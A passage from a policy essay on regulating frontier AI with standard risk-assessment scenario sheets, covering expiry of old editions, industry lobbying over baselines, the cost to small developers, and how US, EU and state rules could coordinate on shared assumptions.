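One objection to writing scenarios now is that bad ones may be hard to remove. Climate researchers lowered the top of their emissions range only 15 years after they introduced RCP8.5, and OFHEO never re-estimated its model. Jackson and colleagues list open questions about how to structure and validate risk models, what they should cover and how to use evidence. Regulators would have to settle nearly all of these at once to make a method compulsory.

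A sheet of assumptions is easier to change than a method, and it leaves those questions open. The regulator can also give each edition an end date. TC260 issued three frameworks in three years, which suggests that yearly updates are practical for a general document, though tests and numbers take more work to update.

If a sheet lapsed on its end date, developers who disliked it would have a reason to delay the next edition with lawsuits and lobbying. It might be better for an expired sheet to become a default, which developers would still have to use unless they explained why its assumptions no longer made sense.

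### Who would influence the authors?

Companies have a strong incentive to influence the wording of a scenario, especially its baseline. If the regulator replaced "without generative AI" with "using last year's AI models", Developer A's added chance of success might fall from 2 points to half a point without any change to its model.

AI companies are already active in this debate. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, points out that it came out the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI changed anyone's mind, and a company has every right to comment on rules that will affect it. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups,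 including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

Excluding companies entirely would also be a mistake, because they know things about their models that officials don't. A regulator could write the sheet itself and invite companies to comment publicly on each entry. It could then publish its reasons and the alternatives it rejected, as the Federal Reserve now intends to do for its models. Officials would still depend on industry for some of their expertise, but outsiders could see which companies asked for a weaker baseline and whether they got one.

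### The cost to small developers

A compulsory assessment costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. If running one scenario properly costs $2m, that is 0.01 per cent for a company with sales of $20bn a year and 4 per cent for one with sales of $50m. Large developers might welcome expensive rules that slow down their smaller rivals.

The original FRONTIER Act dealt with this by making requirements depend on the developer's size. But a small company can also release a dangerous model. Zhang cites an estimate that models anyone can download are only six months to a year behind the best closed ones, and a developer cannot recall them after release. An exemption based on size alone would therefore leave out some models that need careful assessment.

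Basing the duty on what a model can do would be safer. Every developer near the frontier could run a cheap set of screening tests, and only those whose models did well at dangerous tasks would have to complete the full sheet. A hazard scale would suit this, since models at the lowest level would need little further work. Ready-made scenarios could also spare small developers the cost of hiring experts to write their own.

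### Different governments, different scenarios

Developers could face different scenarios from Washington, Brussels and California. The American proposals have moved towards allowing this. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden them. None of the three bills under consideration in December overrides stronger state laws, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want states to be free to add protections.

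Governments also disagree about which risks to cover. The proposed American hazard scale leaves out harmful manipulation of the public, which the EU's Code requires its signatories to assess. The American paper limits oversight to national security and rules out content moderation, so its supporters would probably resist adding manipulation.

Regulators could avoid duplicated work by agreeing on the attacker, the target, the baseline and the point of success. A developer could then measure once how much a model adds to an attacker's chance of success, which is the expensive part of the specimen sheet, and use the result everywhere. Each government could still use its own figures for attacks and harm, and set its own limit. For example, A's measurements give $375m of added harm at 300 attempts a year and $750m at 600, without another test.

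Some disagreement between governments would even be useful. If the EU assumed 300 attacks and the US assumed 3,000 for the same group of targets, both would have to explain the difference. A single worldwide figure would avoid that dispute, but if it were wrong, there would be no other official figure to check it against.
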